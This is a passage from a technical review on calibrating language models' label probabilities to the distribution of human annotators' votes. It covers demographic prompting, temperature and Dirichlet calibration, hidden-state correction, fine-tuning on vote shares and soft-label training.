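Naming the group also added little in later work. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* tested 15 models on three surveys about health, US politics and values. For the strongest model in each of five families, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B, it scored how closely the stated distributions matched each group's real answers. Naming the group raised the average score only from 80.1 to 81.1 out of 100. On the US questions, it made practically no difference (83.5 without the name and 83.4 with it).

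Fine-tuning on survey results works better. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes models trained on groups paired with their answer distributions, which ordinary training text rarely contains. This training reduced the distance between the models' predictions and real groups' answers by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives, the strongest result in favor of group-level predictions.

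A small pilot survey can also help. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the results of a survey on COVID-19 misinformation from a small sample of its responses. They judged each method on how well it reproduced the overall shares, individual answers and relationships between variables. Fine-tuning gave the best balance of the three, but its quality varied between subsamples, so a method that does well on average may still predict poorly for the group a researcher cares about.

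The best results therefore depend on already having answers from people. A polling organization with decades of past surveys has them, but a researcher starting a new labeling task usually does not.

### Too little disagreement within groups

A model can also make the members of a group too similar. In the example above, the variance of a random annotator's answer is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, of which 0.15 comes from disagreement within the groups and 0.09 from the difference between the groups. If a model made group A unanimous for "yes" and group B unanimous for "no", the total variance would be 0.25, close to the true 0.24, even though all the disagreement within the groups had disappeared.

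Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer, even on contentious topics. On those topics, its distributions were closer to the most common opinion among liberals and moderates than to the actual spread of opinion within those groups.

More elaborate prompting doesn't necessarily restore the variety. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested a method that has the model generate claims about a question from the World Values Survey before answering as a particular person. The answers became more diverse, but for half of the questions the claims expressed a single view regardless of the person's demographics.

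The problem also occurs in tasks that don't involve opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) gave 34 models a test in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible number of words on average, but none varied as much as people do, and pooling different models still produced less variation than people show.

Asking an LLM once for a group's whole distribution of answers avoids simulating the group's members one by one, and it worked better for Jang and colleagues. The stated distribution can still be a stereotype, so it needs checking against the group's actual answers.

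### Does an annotator's profile help?

In labeling tasks, researchers often know an annotator's age, gender, race and education, and could give these to a model to predict that person's labels. The best evidence for this comes from small classifiers trained on individual annotators' labels. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained a classifier on the text and a detailed annotator profile, including political ideology and sexuality. They compared it with a model that used only the text and had a separate output for each annotator. The profiles raised F1 from 0.608 to 0.725 for hate speech and from 0.543 to 0.645 for toxicity.

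These gains may have little to do with demographics. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. When the test annotators had also appeared in training, demographic profiles improved the predictions, but an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. Once the model had the ID, adding the profile made no real difference. For new annotators, neither helped noticeably.

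Profiles helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test set. For them, the profile worked like an ID, so the model could learn that this person rates harshly without learning anything about the person's group.

The same thing could explain Zhang and Çöltekin's result, because they split their data by text and not by annotator. Their counts imply that at most one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test set was missing from the training set. They argue that richer profiles carry information that single traits miss, and political ideology may well predict someone's labels better than age does. Testing the same classifier on new annotators would show whether it has learned about groups or individuals.

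For a researcher who has many labels from each annotator, this distinction may not matter. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given annotator IDs also predicted the distribution of ratings better on texts that divided people. But those models predict the judgments of the annotators they were trained on and can't stand in for people who have never labeled anything.

Adding annotators' demographic profiles to the prompt, without any training, has had mixed effects. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available traits on five tasks with five small models. For toxicity, four of the five models improved with the right combination. Mistral-7B improved most. Its agreement with annotators (weighted kappa) rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave their LGBTQ status and political affiliation. For politeness, four models did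 best without any profile, and adding race lowered Llama 3.2 3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three traits work best and that full profiles hurt. But the toxicity data had eight traits, so their comparison is between the best of 28 possible pairs and a single full profile, which favors the pairs. Someone who picks a combination this way should test it on new items before relying on the gain.

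### When a profile produces a stereotype

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether giving a model a demographic profile moves it toward that group's real distribution of ratings, which agreement with individual labels can't show. In the study, 23 open models of up to 70 billion parameters rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were on a five-point scale. Without a profile, the models' token probabilities were generally closer to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators than to those of other groups. For instruction-tuned models, the gap between White and Black annotators averaged the equivalent of moving about 19% of the probability by one point on the scale.

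Adding a demographic profile to the prompt brought the base models closer, on average, to every group's ratings. In the instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for White annotators and men but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and women. The worst results were for offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black annotator moved it further from Black annotators' ratings, by an amount equivalent to shifting 30% of the probability by one point on the rating scale. Larger models were no easier to steer with profiles.

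Each group had only a few ratings per text, so a single text's distribution is very noisy. Averages over thousands of texts are more reliable, and they show what the profiles did. The table compares each group's real difference from the average annotator with the change that the profile caused in instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rating and group | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
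|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Intimacy, Black annotators | +0.048 | +0.030 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators on offensiveness and produced one for women that was absent from the human labels. On politeness, their ratings shifted in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes about which groups take offense.

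A better match after adding a profile can also mislead. Without profiles, the models rated the emails' politeness at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Almost any upward shift therefore brought a model closer to people, even when the group in the profile rated the emails as less polite than average. To test whether a profile works, researchers should compare the change it causes with the real difference between groups, as the table does.

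In these experiments, the models answered as a member of the group. Neither Occhipinti and colleagues nor Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked the models what share of the group would choose each rating. That question is closer to what worked best in the survey experiments, so it is the better one to try first, but it would need the same check.

### What to record

Before using a model's numbers, a researcher should write down which population the numbers are supposed to describe. "People" is too vague. "US adults" and "the crowd workers who labeled this dataset" are both usable, but they may give different shares. Ni and colleagues assume that a dataset's annotators represent the wider annotator population, and the researcher should record this assumption too. If the annotators' demographics are available, the researcher should also record their mix, so that the formula at the start of this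 section can be used to adjust the pooled share to a different mix.

The record should also include the guidelines given to the annotators and to the model. A model that did not receive the annotators' guidelines might apply an everyday idea of hate speech while the annotators applied a written definition, and their disagreement would look like a difference between populations.

Checking each group's shares requires individual votes linked to annotators' traits, so the researcher should note whether the data include them. A few votes per item can be enough. With two votes from each group on each of 200 comments, the standard error of a group's average "yes" share is at most 2.5 points, provided that many different people cast the votes. That is precise enough to detect a model that reports 60% for both groups when the real averages are 90% and 30%. If nobody recorded the annotators' traits,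 the votes can support claims about the pool as a whole but not about any group within it.

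## Correcting the numbers with human labels

A researcher can use human votes on a few hundred items to correct a model's probabilities on the rest. The researcher picks a rule for changing the probabilities, such as making them all less extreme, and sets its parameters to best fit the human labels. The choice of labels often matters more than the choice of rule, although most papers compare rules. Fitting to individual votes brings the probabilities closer to the vote shares, while fitting to majority labels can push them further away.

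### Votes or majority labels

For the comment that 60 of 100 annotators called toxic, let $y^m$ be 1 if annotator $m$ said "yes" and 0 otherwise. The average squared error of a prediction $q$ over the $M$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q-y^m)^2 = (q-\hat\pi)^2 + \hat\pi(1-\hat\pi).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the error is lowest when $q$ equals the vote share $\hat\pi$. A prediction of 0.60 scores 0.24, the token probability of 0.84 scores 0.30, and a prediction of 1 scores 0.40. The log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label each annotator chose) is also lowest at the vote share. Both are proper scoring rules, but absolute error is not, because its average over the votes is 0.48 for a prediction of 0.60 and 0.40 for a prediction of 1. Fitting with absolute error would therefore favor certainty even if the researcher had every vote.

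If the majority label replaces the votes, the squared error for this comment becomes $(q-1)^2$, and the best prediction is 1. A correction fitted to majority labels rarely predicts 1, because it applies one rule to many items and so reflects how often the model's top label matches the majority. Suppose a model gives its top label a probability of 0.84 on each of 100 comments. The top label matches the majority on 90 of them, and an average of 68% of annotators chose it across all 100. Fitting to majority labels would raise the 0.84 to 0.90, and fitting to votes would lower it to 0.68.

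In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used an artificial dataset to show that calibrating a classifier on majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. Simulated annotators agreed completely on two clusters of points and split 70/30 on a third. Temperature scaling on the majority labels chose a temperature of 0.62, which made the classifier's probabilities more extreme. Its calibration error against the majority labels fell from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points, so a researcher with only those labels would have thought the correction had worked. But its error against the labels of randomly drawn annotators rose from 6.3 to 9.6 points.

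The same paper proves why the temperature comes out too low. The proof assumes that the classifier picks the majority label on the contested items and is already more confident than the vote share. Under these assumptions, lowering the temperature always improves the fit to the majority labels of those items, but fitting their votes requires a higher temperature.

A correction does not need many votes per item. Tao and colleagues used half of ChaosNLI's textual-inference items to fit a temperature for the classifier RoBERTa-Large. The calibration error against random annotators was 10.6 points after fitting to majority labels, 3.2 after fitting to all 100 votes, and 2.8 after fitting to one randomly drawn vote per item. Across four datasets with two classifiers each, fitting to one vote per item always gave an error within 0.6 points of fitting to all votes. A random vote is a poor estimate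 of one item's vote share, but the temperature is a single number estimated from all 1,500 items together, so the errors cancel out. Two of the datasets consist of skin images with simulated annotators whose votes depended only on the diagnosis, so ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H are the better evidence.

Tao and colleagues also propose a method for researchers who have only majority labels. It averages the probability that the model assigns to labels other than the majority label, uses this average to estimate how much people disagree, and softens the labels by that amount before fitting. On ChaosNLI, this reduced RoBERTa-Large's error from 10.6 to 4.2 points. The method depends on the average being close to the actual level of human disagreement. For one skin-image classifier, the error fell only from 17.0 to 15.5, while fitting to human votes reduced it to 7.1. With a post-trained language model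 that puts 98% on the majority label, the method would estimate almost no disagreement.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found the same pattern in nine combinations of small classifiers and datasets. The temperature that best fit the votes was higher than the one fitted to single labels, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for textual inference. For BERT-large on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the squared distance from the vote shares was 0.318 after fitting to single labels and 0.265 after fitting to votes. The gap was similar with isotonic regression.

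Dogah's ratios for textual inference probably overstate the effect of the labels because he fitted one temperature on a separate validation set and the other on half of the ChaosNLI test items, which are unusually contested. Tao and colleagues used the same ChaosNLI items for both fits. For DeBERTa, another classifier, they got temperatures of 3.8 and 5.3, a ratio of only 1.4.

### What each rule can change

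Temperature scaling changes each probability $q_k$ to

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on a comment that 70% of people would call toxic. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.70 are 0.85, so the right temperature is 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5. The model also gives 0.95 to another comment, and this time 95% of people agree. The same temperature turns that 0.95 into 0.70 as well, which is 25 points too low.

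If half of the items scored 0.95 are like the first comment and half are like the second, the best temperature is 1.9. Both comments then get 0.825, and each is 12.5 points off. A more flexible curve would do no better, because any rule that uses only the score must give both comments the same probability. This is the same grouping loss as in the cancer example.

Per-category bias correction subtracts the model's average error for each label. If a model gives "anger" an average probability of 12% and people choose it 7% of the time, the correction takes five points off every item's probability of anger, sets any negative results to zero, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It subtracts the same five points even when everyone calls a comment angry.

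Isotonic regression builds its non-decreasing curve by averaging neighboring groups of items that are out of order. Suppose four equally large groups of comments have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their average "yes" shares are 55%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The first two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 52.5%. The other two keep their averages. With more than two labels, researchers usually fit a curve for each label and rescale the results. Isotonic regression was the most effective of three simple corrections for most of the models that Inoshita and colleagues tested on emotion labels.

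Dirichlet calibration lets the probability of every label affect every other. With $K$ labels, it computes

$$q' = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log q + b),$$

where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of $K$ constants, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and everything else is zero. Suppose a model gives entailment 90%, neutral 8% and contradiction 2%. With 0.3 on the diagonal, these become 55%, 27% and 18%. Adding a constant of 0.5 for neutral, because people choose it more often than the model expects, gives 47%, 38% and 15%. The other entries of $W$ can capture patterns such as people often choosing neutral when the model is confident of entailment. The price is $K^2+K$ parameters, which is 12 for three labels but 812 for 28 emotions, so researchers usually add a penalty that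 keeps most of them small.

The table shows how these rules did on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa-Large, in Tao and colleagues' experiments. Lower is better in both columns.

| Rule | Fitted to | Calibration error (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.8 | 0.650 |
| Temperature | Majority labels | 10.6 | 0.537 |
| Dirichlet | Majority labels | 11.6 | 0.535 |
| Temperature | One vote per item | 2.8 | 0.519 |
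| Temperature | All votes | 3.2 | 0.520 |
| Isotonic, top label only | All votes | 2.7 | 0.549 |
| Dirichlet | All votes | 2.6 | 0.510 |

(The squared errors are too large to be distances from the vote shares, as the paper defines them. They probably also include the annotators' own disagreement, which is the same in every row and does not affect the comparison.)

With majority labels, the more flexible rule had a higher calibration error than plain temperature scaling, and a temperature that varied by item did no better (11.4 points). With votes, the simplest rule was already good. Isotonic regression had almost the lowest calibration error but a worse squared error than ordinary temperature scaling, probably because this version corrects only the top label's probability. Squared error and log loss are therefore better measures for comparing methods when the whole distribution matters.

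### A comparison on 14 benchmarks

Tao and colleagues tested classifiers they had trained for the task, as did Dogah. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) tested general language models on 14 benchmarks from eight datasets. The tasks included rating summaries and chatbot replies, choosing between pieces of code, judging textual inference and sentiment, and deciding who was at fault in everyday conflicts. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the corrections started from its token probabilities. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human votes, calculated with natural logarithms, where lower is better.

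| Method | All 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 |
| NAPHA, from probabilities | 0.449 | 0.227 |
| One small neural network | 0.416 | 0.243 |
| NAPHA, from log-probabilities | 0.396 | 0.221 |
| Linear map from the model's label | 0.393 | 0.253 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Hidden-state correction | 0.352 | 0.198 |
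| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 0.338 | 0.184 |

Dirichlet calibration was the best of the rules that use only the model's output. On ChaosNLI it was barely ahead of temperature scaling, and much of its overall lead comes from benchmarks where people nearly always give the same rating. In one of these, about 85% of experts' ratings of the factual consistency of summaries were 5 out of 5. Temperature scaling reduced the distance there from 0.772 to 0.622, while Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.209. Dirichlet calibration has fitted constants that can raise the probability of a 5 for every summary, whereas temperature scaling can't change which rating is most likely.

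A correction can therefore score well while capturing little about individual items. The linear map ignores the model's probabilities and uses only its top label, so on a five-point scale it can output only five different distributions. It still beat temperature scaling by a wide margin. The method comes from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), which gives an example from translation grading where models, unlike people, mostly use the highest grades. It is practical for closed models because it needs only a label. Lyu and colleagues' comparison has no baseline that gives every item the average human distribution, so it is hard to tell how much of each improvement comes from recognizing items people disagree on.

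Noise in the votes also raises every distance in the middle column. Most of the benchmarks have about three raters per item. With three votes, even a perfect predictor would have an average distance of about 0.20 if people split 60/40 between two ratings, and 0.32 if they split evenly among three. The better methods may therefore be closer to the true shares than the column shows. Noise can even reverse a comparison. On sentiment labels with five votes per item, temperature scaling increased the distance from 0.342 to 0.360 but reduced the squared error against individual votes from 0.721 to 0.525. The squared error is more reliable here because it is a proper scoring rule.

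NAPHA, which Steindl and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant to treat contested and clear items differently. It sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the model's distribution and trains a small neural network for each group to output the human shares. Grouping by entropy helps only if the model's uncertainty is related to people's disagreement, and each network gets only a third of the data, which is 72 items on the smallest benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues tested a slightly different version of the method. They used token probabilities, while Steindl and colleagues used soft labels that a language model had written out, and they had to rebuild the method without the original code.

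### Correcting the model from inside

The hidden-state correction can give two items with the same score different probabilities. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers to the next. If $h(x)$ is this list at one layer for item $x$, the method replaces it with

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha\, V a(x)$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The columns of $V$ are a few directions (usually eight) in which the list can move, $a(x)$ says how far to move in each for this item, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. A simple linear function computes $a(x)$ from $h(x)$ and the model's original scores for the ratings. The list $h(x)$ contains information about the text that the final score does not, so the method could in principle learn that one comment scored 0.95 is contested and another is not.

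Lyu and colleagues trained $V$ and the linear function on individual ratings, using the ranked probability score for ordered ratings and the log loss for categories. Of the methods that leave the model's own weights unchanged, theirs had the lowest distance on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, although its average gain over Dirichlet calibration was modest. It also raised the average rank correlation between the model's expected rating and the mean human rating from 0.449 to 0.579, so the gain doesn't come only from learning how often people give each rating.

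Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, did better still on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. The hidden-state method trains at most 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for fine-tuning, but it isn't always faster. On HelpSteer2's ratings of chatbot replies, the whole procedure took about 189 minutes, compared with 210 to 240 for fine-tuning. On ChaosNLI, fitting the hidden-state correction took 238 minutes and fine-tuning took 111. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so anyone who can use the hidden-state method can usually fine-tune instead, which is then the natural choice. The hidden-state method makes sense mainly for storing many corrections for one model.

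The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B. All four models are small and old by current standards, and outsiders can't modify the strongest closed models in this way. For those models, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a statistical model that corrects a language model's ratings. It can include features of the item, such as the length of a chatbot reply, which give it another way to separate items with the same score. The correction improved predictions of human ratings even without these features.

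### Fine-tuning on vote shares

Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuning followed a recipe from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*. For each item, the recipe minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\log q_{\text{maj}}),$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution, $\pi'$ is a slightly altered version of the human vote shares, and $q_{\text{maj}}$ is the probability of the majority label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.8$ worked well. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on textual inference (MNLI) and on ratings of summaries.

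| Training | KL from votes, MNLI | Accuracy, MNLI | KL from votes, summaries | Accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 83.5% | 4.94 | 22.7% |
| Majority labels | 0.74 | 89.2% | 0.74 | 45.8% |
| Vote shares | 0.23 | 89.0% | 0.52 | 46.6% |

Training on vote shares brought the model's distributions much closer to the votes than training on majority labels did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Majority labels also helped a lot, probably because the model gets some of the thousands of training items wrong, which lowers its confidence. KL divergence exaggerates the improvement over the untrained model because it heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities.

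The majority-label term in the formula pulls predictions away from the vote shares. If $\pi'$ equals the true shares, the best prediction for a 60/40 comment is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues include the term to stabilize training. In their tests, removing it left Qwen's divergence on MNLI at 0.23 but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.26 to 0.33. A researcher who needs accurate shares should still compare training with and without it.

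The altered shares $\pi'$ guard against overfitting to a handful of votes. At each training step, the method shifts the observed shares, within a fixed limit, to the values that fit the model's current prediction worst. With the limit Chen, Zhang and colleagues used, a unanimous "yes" could fall as low as 82%, so the model learns not to predict exactly 100%. Without this step, the divergence on summaries rose from 0.52 to 0.64.

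Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, also argue for training on the preferences of a specified population, because using a single label assumes that a subjective question has one right answer. In their experiments, this training improved calibration and made models less sensitive to the order of the options, so it can reduce order bias without repeated requests.

### Training a model to state its confidence

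Another kind of training improves the number that a model writes when asked how sure it is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model writes the number $i$. The training loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} p_i\left(Y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

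If the answer has a probability $\eta$ of being correct, the expected loss is

$$\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_{i=0}^{100} p_i\left(\eta - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

which is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to $100\eta$. An answer that is right two times in three should therefore come with a confidence of 67. Nobody has to supply the correct confidence during training, only whether each answer was right.

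Li, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA questions not used in training. The gains on four other datasets were uneven. Llama's error fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia questions but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on questions with implicit reasoning steps. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, and its error on HotpotQA was still 0.421 after training.

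Reinforcement learning can use the same idea. If a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the confidence it states has no effect on the reward, so nothing stops it from always writing 100%. Subtracting the squared error $(Y-c)^2$ of the stated confidence $c$ changes the expected reward to

$$\eta - \eta(1-\eta) - (\eta-c)^2 = \eta^2 - (\eta-c)^2.$$

The best confidence is now $c = \eta$, and the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

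In both cases, the model learns its chance of being right, so its confidence on the 60/40 comment should depend on which answer counts as right. If that is the majority label, a model that correctly identifies the majority should answer "yes" with 100% confidence. A model that is uncertain which label has the majority might give 75%, which would reflect its own uncertainty rather than the annotators' split. Better training would bring the model closer to these numbers, not to the share of annotators who chose "yes".

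If training instead compares each answer with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, "yes" is right 60% of the time and the ideal confidence is 60%. With the same loss, the model would learn what share of annotators chose its answer, but if there are three or more labels, it wouldn't learn how the remaining votes divide. To get the full distribution, a researcher could ask the model for a share for each label and set $Y$ to 1 if a randomly chosen annotator picked that label. Li, Wu and colleagues didn't test either version, since all their questions had a reference answer.

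### How many labels each method needs

Lyu and colleagues also tested the methods with fewer labels, and on tasks the methods had not been fitted to. The table gives the error against individual votes, where lower is better. The type of score differs between tasks, so numbers are generally comparable only within a row. The last two rows can also be compared with each other because they cover the same seven rating tasks.

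| Task and labelled items | No correction | Temperature | Dirichlet | Hidden-state | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, 100 items | 0.960 | 0.758 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| Coherence of summaries, 100 items | 1.095 | 0.720 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Sentiment, 100 items | 0.728 | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| Sentiment, 1,000 items | 0.728 | 0.527 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |
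| Seven tasks, fitted on another task | 1.096 | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.786 |
| Seven tasks, fitted on the same task | 1.096 | – | 0.489 | 0.473 | 0.450 |

With 100 items, Dirichlet calibration was the best method on two of the three tasks and came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three. With 1,000 items, fine-tuning was clearly the best. Each item had three to five votes, so 100 items required 300 to 500 votes. The hidden-state method and fine-tuning also used the full validation set to choose settings, which added 3,707 labelled items for sentiment. Dirichlet calibration chose its settings by cross-validation within the 100 items, so its results are the most realistic for someone with a small budget.

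Temperature scaling may need even fewer labels. Tao and colleagues found that its error leveled off with 5 to 10% of their fitting items, or about 80 to 160 items on ChaosNLI. But these tests used every vote on each item, and the tests with one vote per item used all the items, so it is less certain that a small number of items with one vote each would be enough. If every item had a score of 0.95 and a vote share near 70%, the corrected probability would have a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 single votes and two with 500.

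Even simple corrections can be unreliable when they are based on very few human labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a rule that multiplies a model's ratings by one constant and adds another. With fewer than about 40 human-rated items, the benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Using the same items as examples in the prompt worked better.

A fixed number of votes is more useful for fitting a correction when spread over more items. Suppose half of the items have a vote share of 95% and half have 70%, as in the temperature example. The average share has a standard error of 1.7 points with one vote on each of 500 items and 2.0 points with five votes on each of 100. The advantage is small, so existing data with several votes per item also works. For testing the correction, a researcher should set aside other items with at least two votes each, because the noise in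 an item's vote share can't be estimated from a single vote.

A correction fitted on one task loses much of its benefit when applied to another. In the seven-task comparison, Dirichlet calibration kept about 60% of its improvement, fine-tuning 48%, and the hidden-state method 39%. The results varied a lot between pairs of tasks. A hidden-state correction fitted to ratings of how fluent summaries are worked almost as well for factual consistency as one fitted to consistency itself (0.201 compared with 0.199), probably because experts gave the top rating about 85% of the time on both. Corrections fitted to chatbot replies or dialogues gave worse results on several of the summary ratings than no correction. Comparing how often people give each rating on the two tasks is therefore worthwhile before reusing a correction, but labelling 100 items from the new task and fitting a fresh Dirichlet calibration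 is usually safer.

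## Whether soft labels beat hard labels in training and in regression

Researchers mostly use labels to train a classifier or as the outcome in a regression. Hard labels work for both, so soft labels are worth the effort of getting them only if they improve the results.

### How a classifier learns from soft labels

For each training item, a classifier outputs a probability $q_k$ for every label $k$. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce

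$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log q_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability that the item's soft or hard label gives to $k$. Training moves the classifier's score for label $k$ in proportion to $\pi_k - q_k$, so a soft label of 0.6 for "yes" stops raising the classifier's probability at 0.6, while a hard label keeps pushing it toward 1.

Singh and colleagues compared training on soft labels with training on hard labels, using ChaosNLI, politeness ratings, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, many of them contested. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions and the annotators' votes by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness and 32% on images. The paper reports 32% as the average reduction, but the three figures average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change reliably on the other two datasets.

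Soft labels from human votes differ from an ordinary dataset's hard labels in several ways at once. They are less extreme, they vary from item to item, and collecting the votes may have replaced some wrong labels with right ones. Of these differences, only the variation from item to item requires knowing the vote shares.

### Label smoothing as a free alternative

Label smoothing makes hard labels less extreme without any extra annotation. It takes a fixed amount of probability $\alpha$ from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels:

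$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With three labels, smoothing at $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the majority label 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, on every item. Kohli trained the classifier DeBERTa on 2,179 ChaosNLI items with five strengths of smoothing and compared the results with training on all 100 votes per item. The table shows two of the five strengths. The "clear" column covers the third of the test items with the least human disagreement, and the "contested" column covers the third with the most.

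| Training labels | Accuracy | KL from votes | KL, clear items | KL, contested items | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| 100 votes | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.3$, which doesn't need the vote shares, gave more than half of the improvement in KL divergence that training on votes gave. The stronger smoothing had a lower divergence than votes on contested items, but it more than doubled the divergence on clear ones. No strength of smoothing noticeably improved the entropy correlation, because a classifier can't learn which items divide people from labels that are equally soft everywhere. Fitting a temperature after training did not close the gap either. The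 advantage of votes also held when Kohli trained on 80 annotators' votes and tested against the other 20. The difference in accuracy between votes and majority labels could be due to chance.

Three votes per item gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes gave, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. These figures are slightly higher than a small annotation budget would give, because the experiment used all 100 votes on each validation item to decide when to stop training.

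The fair comparison for a language model's soft labels is therefore with smoothed labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Llama 3's soft labels matched ChaosNLI votes about as well as one trained on five human votes per item, but they did not include smoothed labels in the comparison. A researcher who already has one hard label per item should check whether the model's probabilities improve on it by more than smoothing does.

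### Better labels or softer labels

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting wrong labels from the effect of making labels soft. They used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a neural network made each image by blending two digits. The original labels of the blended images came from a digit classifier's probabilities. About six of the study's 480 participants judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The human majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones.

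They then trained three small neural networks on the original labels, the new human majority labels and the human soft labels, to separate the effect of relabeling from the effect of softness. On blended images where people disagreed, switching from original to majority labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and switching from majority to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3. On ordinary MNIST, whose labels were already good, relabeling made little difference and soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points.

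The results for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, show how badly a model's soft labels can do. These results are again for the blended images where people disagreed, and are scored against the human labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL from human soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier's probabilities | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority labels | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 65.1% | 0.48 |

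Human hard labels beat the digit classifier's probabilities, which are soft labels, on both measures. Testing only against the classifier's own labels would not have shown this, because the network trained on those labels scored 88.0% on that test.

A language model asked about text may well match human judgments more closely than a digit classifier did on blended images. The study also didn't include label smoothing, so part of the gain from human soft labels could have come from softening alone. But it shows that soft labels help little if their probabilities don't follow human judgments.

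### Distilling a model's confidence into BERT

Another option is to train a small classifier on a language model's stated confidence, in the hope that the classifier will be better calibrated than the language model. In a study of social-science measurement, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness, and to state the probability that each rating was within a set distance of the human rating. They divided the scale into 10 or 11 classes. If the model rated a text 72 with 60% confidence, the class containing 72 got a probability of 0.6 and the other classes shared the remaining 0.4. They trained BERT on these soft labels.

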